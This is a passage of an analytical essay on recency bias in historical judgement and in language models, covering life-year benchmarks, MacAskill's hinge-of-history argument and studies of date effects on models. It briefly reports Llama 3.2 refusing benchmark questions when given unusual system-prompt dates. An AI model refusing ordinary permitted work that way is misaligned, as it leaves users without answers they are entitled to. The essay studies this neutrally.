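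The Economist, in *Two thousand years in one chart* (2011), suggested measuring history by the number of people alive. If ordinary people make history, then "two people make twice as much history as one", and the 7 billion alive in 2011 were making it seven times as fast as the 1 billion alive in 1811.

### Counting years of life

The unit for this is the life-year, one person living for one year. The number of life-years between two dates is roughly the average of the starting and ending populations multiplied by the number of years. Between 1900 and 1910, for example, the population grew from about 1,625 million to 1,750 million, which gives 16.9 billion life-years.

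The table below adds up such stretches from 1000 to 2005, about when the students answered. The figures up to 1900 are by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, from a U.S. Census Bureau table of published estimates. Those for 1910 to 1940 come from the United Nations, and the later ones from the Bureau, as listed in *Estimates of historical world population*.

| Period | Average population (millions) | Life-years (billions) | Share of life-years | Share of calendar years |
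|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 347 | 174 | 21% | 50% |
| 1500–1800 | 595 | 178 | 22% | 30% |
| 1800–1900 | 1,231 | 123 | 15% | 10% |
| 1900–2005 | 3,239 | 340 | 42% | 10% |

The 42% figure is fairly robust. The highest published figures for each date before 1900 give 38%, and the lowest give 43%. These estimates are less independent than they seem, because the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out. But even if the true population was twice as high throughout those five centuries, the share since 1900 would still be 34%.

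Births give a lower benchmark than life-years because most people born before 1900 had short lives. Adding up the birth estimates in the Population Reference Bureau's (PRB) *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts about 26% of births since 1000 after 1900. PRB's early figures may be too high. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* argues that they imply a shorter life expectancy than any population is known to have had for long. If there were 40 births a year per 1,000 people before 1750, instead of PRB's 50 to 60, the share would be about 32%.

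Measuring by economic output gives recent years much more weight. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economist has an elegant picture* (2011), 55% of all output since AD 1 came in the twentieth century and another 23% between 2001 and 2010.

Dividing the survey's ratio of recent to older nominations by the same ratio for a benchmark (years, births, life-years or output) shows how many times as much weight the students gave each recent unit of that benchmark as each older one.

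| Benchmark | Share since 1900 | Extra weight for events (72%) | Extra weight for persons (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1000 | 10% | 22 | 30 |
| Births since 1000 | 26% | 7 | 10 |
| Life-years since 1000 | 42% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Output since AD 1 (to 2010) | 78% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Counting life-years therefore explains about half of the gap between the calendar and the students' answers, leaving 30 percentage points unexplained for events and 36 for persons.

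The figure for events is too generous to the students, because only the question about persons had a 1,000-year limit. *A timeline of human experience*, an unsigned blog post, estimates that human history up to 2025 totals about 1.7 trillion life-years. On that estimate, the years from 1900 to 2005 hold about 22% of all life-years up to the survey, and the extra weight for events is 9. The post cites another estimate almost twice as high, which would make the extra weight even larger.

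Economic output explains the whole skew, but it is a poor measure of significance. By that measure, a year of a rich person's life is many times more important than a year of a poor person's, so a famine among subsistence farmers would count for very little.

If students had given every life-year equal weight, the nineteenth century would have received about 15% of the events they named from the years since 1000. It received 7% of all the events they named. All earlier periods together received at most 21%, so the nineteenth century did no better per life-year than the eight centuries before it. Going back in time, the students' weight per life-year fell by nearly three-quarters at about 1900 and then stayed level. Population growth can't explain such a sudden drop. The world wars may explain some of it, but 1900 is also roughly as far back as the memories of the students' grandparents and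 great-grandparents reach.

The study by James Pennebaker and others fits this account. In each period it covered, the latest tenth supplied at least three of the ten leading events. The final century of the millennium held about 40% of the life-years, so its three events were no more than its share. But the final decade of the last 100 years held only about 18%, and the final year of the last ten only about 11%. Top-ten lists are a coarse measure, but population growth seems to be a good explanation for the skew toward recent events over a thousand years and to explain almost none of it over ten.

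### Does age make an event more significant?

Population growth is one reason to give recent events more weight, since a war or an invention can now reach billions of people within a few years. Another is that the world now changes faster. William MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that the world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot go on for long. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If decisive technologies appear at some point in history, people are more likely to find them in a period of rapid invention. But rapid change can also make a new thing obsolete sooner, and an event is not very significant if its effects vanish in ten years.

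The recent past may also be more useful for decisions. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The latest bias to worry about*, says that relying on it makes sense when little is changing. During Barack Obama's presidency, for example, anyone who expected another yearly fight over health care was right. But if nothing ever changed, evidence from 1850 would be as good as last year's. Recent evidence is better when conditions have been stable lately but were different before. Usefulness for forecasting is different from significance. Last month's inflation figure is a better guide to next month's than the hyperinflation of 1923, but the hyperinflation had far greater effects.

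Older events, however, have had longer to affect people. By 2005, people had lived about 640 billion life-years since 1500 but only about 90 billion since 1990. An event in 1500 that still affected everyone could therefore have influenced about seven times as many life-years as a similar event in 1990. Without population growth, the ratio would have been about 34, because 505 calendar years had passed since 1500 and only 15 since 1990.

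Older events also affect everything that comes after them. The way people fought the Second World War depended on steel, railways and oil, which depended on earlier inventions. But crediting older events with everything that depended on them would always make the oldest events the most significant. It is better to ask what would have happened without a given event. MacAskill mentions that people developed agriculture independently in several places within a fairly short time. Farming changed nearly everything that followed, but if any one of those groups had not started, others would have.

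Older events have less of an advantage when future consequences also count. MacAskill observes in a footnote that the first person who ever lived has only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the person in the middle of all human history. If trillions of people are still to come, almost as many people will live after an event of 2000 as after an event of 1500. The more significant event is then the one whose effects last, and Danto's Ideal Chronicler could not yet tell which one will.

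### The belief that one's own time is special

In a 1974 article, the American media scholar Jib Fowles called this belief *chronocentrism*. The journalist Tom Standage later described it as the egotism of thinking that one's own generation stands "on the very cusp of history". Bellemare's *Chronocentrism* illustrates this definition with Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History* and Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*. Unlike recency bias, chronocentrism sets the present above the future as well as the past. Recency bias also doesn't require thinking the present is special, since someone can overrate the 1990s compared with the 1890s without believing that.

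In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes this as an example of how the present seems more important than it is. Li Si exaggerated, but he was living through something very significant. The ruler did unify China, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

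The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known modern claim of this kind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He reasoned that science was changing the world faster than ever, that humanity might destroy itself, and that if it survived the next few centuries it could spread through the galaxy and be much safer.

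MacAskill describes two views that could support Parfit. On the *time of perils* view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now because people have invented weapons that could end humanity but don't yet have the wisdom or the space settlements that would protect it. On the *value lock-in* view, some technology will soon let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. In the best-known version of this view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that technology is artificial intelligence more capable than people.

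### MacAskill's argument from low prior odds

To test Parfit's claim, MacAskill replaces "important" with *influential*. A time's influence is the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. This differs from significance, because someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have steered him away from politics, but chose not to, would have been highly influential while changing nothing.

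MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether to give money now or later. At a 5% return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

His version of the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. To set the prior, meaning the probability before looking at any specific evidence, he uses Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, which tells people to reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who will ever live:

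probability of being among the top *m* of *n* people = *m* / *n*

If people settle just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. A randomly chosen person's chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion. Even with a hundred trillion people, it would be one in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a low prior. Bayes's rule in its odds form is

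odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Getting from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of about 3. MacAskill says that the arguments for a time of perils or value lock-in are informal and can't be worth millions of times as much.

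He adds that the conclusion is "fishy", like dealing a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order. Perfect order is as improbable as any other order, but it has a plausible alternative explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the cards. Similarly, people may feel they live at the hinge of history because of poor reasoning, since they notice what is happening around them more easily than what happened long ago or will happen later.

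Suppose, for illustration, that this century has a one in 1,000 chance of being the hinge, and that people would conclude it is the hinge 90% of the time if it were and 5% of the time if it weren't. Their conclusion would then raise the probability only to about 2%, because false alarms would far outnumber correct identifications, as they did with the diplomats' labels.

MacAskill accepts that some facts make our time unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single disaster could kill everyone, and one person can contact almost anyone else instantly. Growth is also exceptionally fast. He says that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the current 10,000-year period.

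That concession greatly weakens the astronomical prior. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, a 10% probability gives this century one chance in 1,000, which is still low, but ordinary evidence could change it. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether this century is more influential than the next few. MacAskill argues that it probably isn't, because influence has been rising. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done little about them. MacAskill expects our descendants to know more than we do, just as we know more than people did in 1600, 1920 or even 1970, which would be a reason to save money for them.

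### Replies

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will. If people knew that MacAskill's version was true, they would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction.

Mogensen's repair is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If *N* is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is then E(1/*N*), where E means the average over all possibilities weighted by their probability. This can be very different from 1/E(*N*).

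Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion follow. The small possibility hardly affects E(*N*), so 1/E(*N*) is still about one in a million trillion. But

E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × (almost nothing) ≈ 1/77,000

which is some thirteen orders of magnitude larger.

The correction is right, but nearly all of the 1/77,000 comes from the possibility that nobody comes after us. The correction doesn't raise the chance that we are exceptionally influential if humanity has a long future, which MacAskill thinks Parfit also believed.

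Mogensen's objections to the argument from rising influence are more damaging. MacAskill's argument requires our time to be more influential than any earlier one, and the Self-Sampling Assumption gives that claim a low prior too. It is also strange for later people to have more influence, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse.

MacAskill avoids the problem by leaving out whatever people achieve through investment, but Mogensen can't find a clear line between investing and spending. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investing, but seems to count shaping a society's values through religion as spending. If investing means using resources for the sake of the distant future, everything that people concerned with that future want to do is investing.

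The decision also depends on how spending at a given time compares with investing at that same time. If the value of both has risen equally since 1600, the rise is no reason to wait.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a prior that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill rejects it because its results depend heavily on which group of people one counts, and because it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. But his own prior also requires choosing a group, and he has to correct it afterwards for how early we live. The two priors might end up giving fairly similar results.

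### What could evidence settle?

Evidence can settle some of the factual questions behind the claim that we live in a time of perils. In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave asteroids as a reason to settle other planets. MacAskill replies that astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and over 95% of those more than 1 km across, and he puts the yearly risk of a collision at about one in 100 million. He also notes that other planets would give little protection against the risk Ord considers largest, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Whether AI could lock in values is also partly an empirical question. MacAskill complained in 2020 that the arguments were informal, but researchers have measured AI systems' abilities much more since then.

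Historians could also check how reliable the feeling of living at a turning point is by collecting many past claims like Li Si's, including the forgotten ones, and comparing them with what later happened. This would replace the invented 5% in the example above with a measured rate of false alarms. No amount of data will settle which group of people to treat oneself as a random member of, or where to draw the line between spending and investing.

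The students' skew is easier to test. The 105 years before 1900 held about 27% of the life-years between 1000 and 1900, while the 105 years before 2005 held about 42% of those between 1000 and 2005. A survey in 1900 should have shown a much weaker skew if people give every life-year the same weight, but about as strong a skew if each generation favours its own recent past. Nobody ran such a survey, but researchers could count how many pages of world histories published around 1900 cover the nineteenth century.

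## Do language models, working from memory, favour recent events?

Nobody seems to have published a test in which language models rank events from different eras by importance, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Some models distinguish recent years more sharply than distant ones, much as people do. But models working from memory sometimes repeat outdated facts, and they cite older papers than human authors do. Both tendencies probably come from the training text.

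### How much text does each year get?

A model working from memory can draw only on what people had written before its training cutoff. Writers cover more events from recent years than from earlier ones, but they have had less time to write about each recent event.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) provides a rough measure of the first effect. The researchers turned Wikipedia's lists of notable events from 2015 to April 2025, covering 22 countries and the world, into 23,446 questions. About 930 questions a year came from 2015 to 2017, and about 4,100 a year from January 2023 onwards. Part of the rise is an artefact, because the researchers could use an event only if they could still fetch a source that Wikipedia cited, and older links are more likely to be broken. They lost about 3,600 events, some because websites blocked access. Even if all of these dated from 2015 to 2017 and each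 had produced two questions, the yearly rate since 2023 would still be higher.

A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Let *a* be the age of an event at the cutoff, in years. Suppose that the number of events writers cover shrinks at a rate *g* for each year further back, and that the text about any one event builds up towards a final amount over a typical time *τ*. The text about events of age *a* is then proportional to

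e^(−*ga*) × (1 − e^(−*a*/*τ*))

The volume of text is zero for events at the cutoff, peaks for events of age *a* = *τ* × ln(1 + 1/(*gτ*)), and falls slowly for older ones. With invented values of 0.05 for *g* and 2 years for *τ*, the peak comes 4.8 years before the cutoff. Events from half a year before the cutoff have 30% as much text as those at the peak, and events from 40 years before have 19%. A model whose judgements depended only on the volume of text would favour the recent past but neglect the latest events.

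Real training sets are messier, partly because people often write about the past. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model classify about 500 newly collected texts. It labelled 98% of the Wikipedia texts historical and 92% of the BBC texts recent. Developers who publish details of their data usually give the date of collection, which is a poor guide to the period a text describes. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), for example, lists 60 web crawls used to train a European model, 12 from 2018 and 5 from 2023, but a crawl from 2023 also picks up pages that are many years old.

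To measure how up to date language models' knowledge is, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and recorded which month's versions each model predicted best. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile best matched versions from March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. But the RedPajama models best matched versions from about 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. The cause was old copies of articles, which keep turning up in new web crawls and which deduplication programs often miss. These models all date from early 2024 or before, and developers may have become better at filtering since.

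### Which years seem alike?

The spacing of years in a model's answers resembles the compression of felt time in people, according to Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (most similar), for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. That gave a million ratings per model. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then tested how well three formulas predicted it:

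- The plain logarithmic distance between years *i* and *j* is |ln *i* − ln *j*|, which treats years as ordinary numbers.
- The edit distance is the number of characters that must change to turn one year into the other.
- The reference distance uses the logarithm of each year's distance from a fixed year *R*, which Li and colleagues set at 2025. It is the difference between the two logarithms if both years are on the same side of *R*, and their sum if they are on opposite sides.

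The formulas disagree strongly about recent years. Here are their predictions for the outbreaks of the two world wars, and for the fall of the Berlin Wall and the annexation of Crimea:

| Formula | 1914 and 1939 | 1989 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logarithmic | 0.0130 | 0.0125 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 4 |
| Reference (*R* = 2025) | 0.26 | 1.19 |

Li and colleagues write that the reference distance predicted the ratings best in most models, but their figures show that it did so in six of the 12. These included GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, where it accounted for 54%, 58% and 63% of the variation. In another of the six, Qwen2.5-3B, it accounted for only 4%. The plain logarithm did better for Gemini 2.0 Flash and edit distance for Qwen2.5-32B, while none of the formulas predicted the ratings of the two smallest Llama models. The formulas seem to predict larger models' ratings better,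 but not reliably.

The choice of 2025 is also open to doubt. The researchers fixed it in advance because they thought a fitted value would be impossible to interpret. They separately looked for the stretch of years that each model distinguished most sharply, which should lie near the model's "present". They found a fairly clear one in only five models, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. A control experiment also casts doubt on the formula centred on 2025. It presented 1525 to 2524 as numbers instead of years, and the plain logarithm fitted best for most models, as one would expect. For GPT-4o, however, the formula centred on 2025 still fitted slightly better. Either GPT-4o treats four-digit numbers as years, or the formula captures something other than time.

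Li and colleagues also found that a small share of units inside the ten open models responded more strongly to a year than to the same digits labelled as a number. In the larger models, these units were least active for years near the present, and their activity rose roughly with the logarithm of distance from it. The pattern may come from the training text, because three separate models that only convert text into lists of numbers also placed distant years close together.

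Ratings of how similar two years are do not measure how important those years were. A model may rate 1601 and 1602 as nearly identical because little in its training text distinguishes them, yet it could still rate both as very important. Research on how people experience time has the same limit, as does the follow-up paper *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that a model's similarity ratings peak at the present and fade to neutral over about 50 years into the past.

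### Nostalgia bias

Other researchers have found a bias towards the past. Zhu and colleagues define *nostalgia bias* as over-reliance on historical data, and *neophilia bias* as the opposite. They measured these biases by models' accuracy on forecasting questions, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a given day. For each of 30 models, they compared questions that closed in the 20 months before its release with questions that closed 20 to 80 months before. The most common result was higher accuracy on the older questions, and the advantage grew with the age of the questions.

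"Bias" is a misleading name here, because a model can answer questions about 2017 more accurately without favouring that year. The method also counts back from each model's release, which can come months after its training cutoff, so some of the "present" questions may concern events after the training text ended.

Later researchers tried to separate missing knowledge from preference. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which one person replaced another in a post such as head of state, chief executive or head coach, then asked four small open models who holds the post. In 53 to 54% of cases the models gave the former holder a higher probability than the current one. A model may never have learned the newer name, so the researchers kept only the cases in which it could produce that name when the question included a date.

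Among the remaining cases, between 4% and 10% showed a real conflict, in which the model favoured the old name by default and the new one when given a date. Adding a one-line prefix with the date led the model to give the newer name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. The researchers also copied part of the model's internal state from the dated question into the undated one, which changed the answer in 72 to 85% of cases. So the model had stored the newer fact but defaulted to the older one.

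Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour the older name because it appeared more often in the training text, though they tested this only indirectly. If they are right, models judging significance could also favour the events that people have written about for longest. However, the effect is small in these data, and the comparison is imperfect because the holder of a post changes, whereas later events do not replace the Second World War.

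### Older papers than the authors chose

Researchers choose their references partly by judging which earlier work matters, so citations reflect judgements of significance more closely than the names of office-holders do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and removed the 63,944 sentences containing citations. For each gap, they gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited. The models had to name real papers and write a replacement sentence. The researchers then compared the models' choices with those of the human authors, sorting the sentences by whether they supported earlier work, contrasted with it or only mentioned it.

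The models generally chose older papers than the human authors did. The difference was largest for contrasting citations, where the human authors cited work 2.25 years old on average and the models cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older. For example, one paper cited a 2024 finding that language models fail to use an understanding of other minds when they make decisions. In its place, GPT-5.1 cited a 2023 paper on the apparent emergence of such an understanding and wrote a sentence agreeing with it.

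The models also favoured highly cited work. When supporting a claim, they chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. This preference doesn't fully explain the age gap, because the difference in citation counts was much smaller for contrasting citations, where the age gap was widest. Two models even chose less cited papers than the human authors did in that category.

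Some of the age gap is unavoidable, because all 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Liu, Chen and colleagues arranged this so that the models could not have seen the answers, but the human authors could therefore cite recent work the models had never encountered. To check the effect of this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cited works from before 2024. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others. They did not report the overall gap for these works, so it is unclear how much of it remains.

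The models' invented citations may also exaggerate the age difference. The researchers could match 87% of the human citations to a publication database, but only 40 to 82% of the models' citations. In a sample of unmatched titles, 79% of GPT-5.1's and 97% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were garbled or fabricated. If models are more likely to get the titles of older, well-known papers right, the matched citations will look older than the full set the models tried to cite. A further check compared the models and the human authors on the same gaps, using only those where each had at least one matched citation, but it still left out the citations that failed to match. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 live web search, but measured only the tone of its citations, not their age.

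The comparison shows only that the models favour older work more than the authors do. Even a clean result would not show that the models are biased towards older work, because the authors' own choices are not a ground truth. Authors may cite two-year-old rivals because reviewers expect it or because everyone is talking about them. Checking in 2035 whose choices other researchers still cite would give some evidence about whose judgement was better, although by then models may have written many of the citations.

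### What models can recall

Like people, models can name only the events they recall, and studies disagree about how their recall varies with date. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) reports better knowledge of recent information than of older information, except for a decline at the latest dates. Almeida and colleagues tested nine models on events from 2015 to 2025 and found that accuracy was fairly stable through 2022, then dropped sharply as the models reached their training cutoffs. GPT-4.1 scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o overall but only 2 points higher on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from newer training text.

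Across millennia of history, models seem to be least accurate about the recent past. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, tested seven models on HiST-LLM, a set of expert-level questions drawn from a database of past societies. The models were most accurate on the period from 8000 to 3000 BC and least accurate on 1500 to the present. The volume of text can't explain this, because models have certainly read more about the last five centuries than about the Neolithic. The questions about early societies may be easier to guess, for instance if they ask whether a society had something that hardly any society had at the time.

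In Almeida and colleagues' results, accuracy depended more on an event's country than on its date. Even for events before 2023, accuracy was at least 20 points lower for nine of the 22 countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Average accuracy rose with a country's economic output (rank correlation 0.73). Asking in the local language made little difference for most countries but greatly lowered accuracy for Ethiopia (in Amharic) and Papua New Guinea (in Tok Pisin). If a model's list of important events seems skewed towards one period, that may be because the model is much more accurate about some countries than others.

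### The nearest things to a direct test

The closest equivalent of a nomination study for models is *One world, one opinion?* (Goethals and Rhue, 2024), which asked about people. It put questions such as "Who is the greatest leader?" to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 in ten languages, combining 15 professions with five adjectives and repeating each question five times, for 11,250 answers. The answers concentrated on very few names. Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the answers about computer scientists and Adam Smith in 96% of those about economists, while Isaac Newton was the mathematician named most often in every language.

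Goethals and Rhue did not analyse the answers by era, but the leading names they discuss are all those of dead people. The top political figure was Gandhi, Mao Zedong or Nelson Mandela, depending on the language. George W. Bush was a common answer among the students whom James Liu's team surveyed while he was president. This suggests that models favour the newest names less than students do, though the comparison is loose. The models were asked about the "greatest" figures, which implies admiration more than the students' question about who had the "most impact, good or bad". Developers may also train models to avoid praising living politicians.

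Agarwal and Ciucă (2025), in *Supernova Event Dataset*, did ask models to rank events, but only within a single article. Each model read a long text, such as a Wikipedia article on a war or a biography, and ranked its five most critical events. On the 2008 financial crisis, Phi-4 and Orca 2 ranked the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers first, while Qwen 2.5 chose the subprime mortgage crisis that led to it. On the origins of neural networks, only o3 included the announcement of the 2024 Nobel Prize, in fifth place. The prize can hardly have contributed to research done decades earlier, so its inclusion may reflect recency bias, but it is one item in one list. Rankings within one article also can't show how a model compares events from different subjects, such as the Reformation and the invention of the internet.

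An early informal comparison, Yennie Jun's *World History Through the Lens of AI* (2023), has a similar limit. Jun asked three models for the most important events of 1910, and none of their answers included Japan's annexation of Korea. Since the question covers a single year, the omission points to a bias of place and culture rather than time. The models are also several generations old.

### How to test it

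In a direct test, historians from many countries would rate the significance of events from, say, 1500 to 2020 before anyone ran a model. The researchers would then pair events with equal ratings but very different dates, and ask a model without retrieval which event in each pair changed more. A model with no recency bias should choose the later event about half the time. Detecting a preference as small as 55% to 45%, with the usual 80% chance of success, would require about 780 independent pairs. Repeated questions about the same pair would not count as independent pairs, and each pair should appear in both orders to cancel any order effect.

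Ratings of single events would allow a more detailed analysis. Let *J* be the model's rating, *B* the historians' rating, *t* the number of years from the event to the training cutoff, and *M* the amount of text about the event in a large public collection from before the cutoff. The researchers would fit

ln *J* = *c* + *b* ln *B* − *k* ln *t* + *m* ln *M*

where *c*, *b*, *k* and *m* are constants. A positive *k* means that the model marks events down as they recede, and *k* = 1/2 would match the square-root curve that roughly fits people's nominations. A negative *k* means that the model favours the old. The fit should be run with and without *M*. If *k* is positive without *M* and disappears with it, the model overrates recent events because people have written more about them. That would still be a recency bias in the model's answers, but one that comes from its training text.

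The weak point is *B*, because historians may also overrate the recent past, and a model that matched them perfectly would then score as unbiased. Testing the model with and without dates avoids this problem, much as *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* swaps the dates on search passages. But a model will recognise the Second World War with or without a date. The researchers could restrict this part to obscure events, such as a local uprising or a bridge collapse, and keep only those that the model cannot date to within 20 years from a description alone. They could also invent events and date the same description 1890 in one version and 1990 in another. The description would have to state the number of people affected and the consequences over the following decades, since a model could otherwise reasonably assume that the later event affected more people because the world's population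 was larger.

The test should run in several languages, with equal numbers of events from each region. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports that models credit inventions to different people depending on the language of the question. *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017) found that accounts of Western European countries cover the medieval and early modern periods heavily, while accounts of African countries concentrate on colonisation and its end. A set of events drawn mostly from African history would therefore make a model seem to favour the late nineteenth century, even if it had no preference for that period.

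Finding enough events should not be difficult. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) draws on a database of more than 10 million events from Wikipedia in ten languages, though coverage varies by language. The part taken from Wikipedia's "On This Day" pages has almost 25,000 general events in Spanish but fewer than 3,000 in Hindi.

Repeating the test on successive versions of one model would help to separate the effect of an event's age from that of its content. An event from 2021 is two years old for a model with a 2023 cutoff and five years old for one with a 2026 cutoff. If the formula for the volume of text is roughly right, the event's rating should rise at first as people write more about it, and then slowly fall. Later models also differ in many other ways, so the best subjects would be open models whose developers publish their training data and change little besides the cutoff between versions.

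## Do language models prefer text that carries a newer date?

Liu and colleagues found that models citing papers from memory chose older ones than human authors did. Models given dated text tend to prefer newer text instead. Two groups have run date-label tests, which change the date on a text but not its content, and all the models they tested seemed to favour the newer label. The size of this preference is hard to establish, partly because one test's design can't separate it from random changes in the models' choices. The few results on the strongest models of late 2026 suggest that dates affect them much less.

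### A hundred passages with invented dates

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* tested seven language models as rerankers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each of 129 queries from two standard collections, a fast search program picked 100 passages that shared words with the query, and the model ordered them by relevance.

Each model first ranked the passages without dates. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the model rank them again. They dated the last-ranked passage January 1, 2025, the one above it January 1, 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which they dated January 1, 1926. A model unaffected by dates should have returned roughly the same list, while one that ranked only by newest date should have reversed it.

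The average date of the top ten passages became newer for all seven models. The shift ranged from 0.8 years, for the larger Qwen2.5 model on one collection, to 4.8 years, for the smaller Llama 3 model on the other. Larger models generally changed their rankings less than smaller ones from the same company.

In another experiment, researchers asked the four open models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. On average, the models reversed between 9% and 25% of their choices.

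### What would reshuffling alone produce?

The weakness of the ranking experiment is that the best passages always got the oldest dates, so almost any change to the top ten makes it newer. A passage that first came in at rank *r* carries the year 1925 + *r*, so the reported shift is simply

shift = (average former rank of the passages now in the top ten) − 5.5

This is zero if the top ten passages stay the same, and it can never be negative.

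| What the model does on the second ranking | Shift in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Repeats its first ranking | 0 years |
| Puts the oldest dates first | 0 years |
| Replaces ranks 8 to 10 with three passages from around rank 25 | 4.8 years |
| Puts the passages in random order | 45 years |
| Puts the newest dates first | 90 years |

A model with an extreme preference for old text would therefore seem perfectly unbiased. Three passages changing places for any reason could produce the largest shift in the study. The researchers checked that every shift differed significantly from zero, but a measure that can't be negative will pass that check whenever a ranking is slightly unstable.

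The researchers also describe a seesaw pattern, in which the top of the list becomes newer, the bottom becomes older and the middle hardly changes. Random reshuffling would produce this too, because passages at either end of a list can only move towards the middle.

Besides the dates, the two rankings differed in their starting order. The models worked through the list in overlapping groups of ten, starting from the search program's order the first time and from their own first ranking the second time. A second pass would probably have changed the order even without dates. The paper doesn't report a second pass without dates or a run with the dates reversed.

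The experiment with pairs has a similar gap. The researchers count every reversed choice as a preference for the newer date, but a model with no such preference might reverse some choices after any small change to the text. They could have measured how often that happens by also putting the newer date on the passage the model had already chosen.

### Changing only today's date

A study of the date in the system prompt, rather than the date on a text, gives a rough idea of how unstable models are. The system prompt is hidden text that many chat models read before the user's message, and software often inserts the current date into it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four benchmarks, changing only the date. The benchmark questions, such as maths problems and coding tasks, did not depend on the date.

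Changing the date from one to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions that the computer processed at once. The changes mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about 2 points. The models were sensitive to the date but did not favor newer ones. January 1, 1970, which a computer with a faulty clock might insert, raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others.

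Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found that some dates far from the present, such as one in 1963 and one in 3846, lowered the two Llama models' scores by 19 to 37 points on some benchmarks. Llama 3.2 often refused to answer when given such dates, sometimes because the supposed current year did not fit its stated training cutoff.

The date also affected how another model judged the answers. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers that a single model had given under two ordinary dates, without knowing which date each answer came from. When the answers differed, it consistently picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons. None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default, so someone who repeats a test a week later may get different results without changing anything.

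These figures help interpret the reversed choices in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that reversed 25% of its choices, switched between right and wrong answers on 6.3% of the benchmark questions. Instability alone seems unlikely to explain a rate four times as high, but it could explain much of the 9% for the larger Qwen2.5 model. The comparison is loose, because a model may switch more easily between two equally relevant passages than between a right and a wrong answer.

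### Swapping 1950 and 2025

A better design tests each text with both dates. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two LLM judges choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text in the pair.

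| Judge and task | First text labelled 2025 | First text labelled 1950 | Shift |
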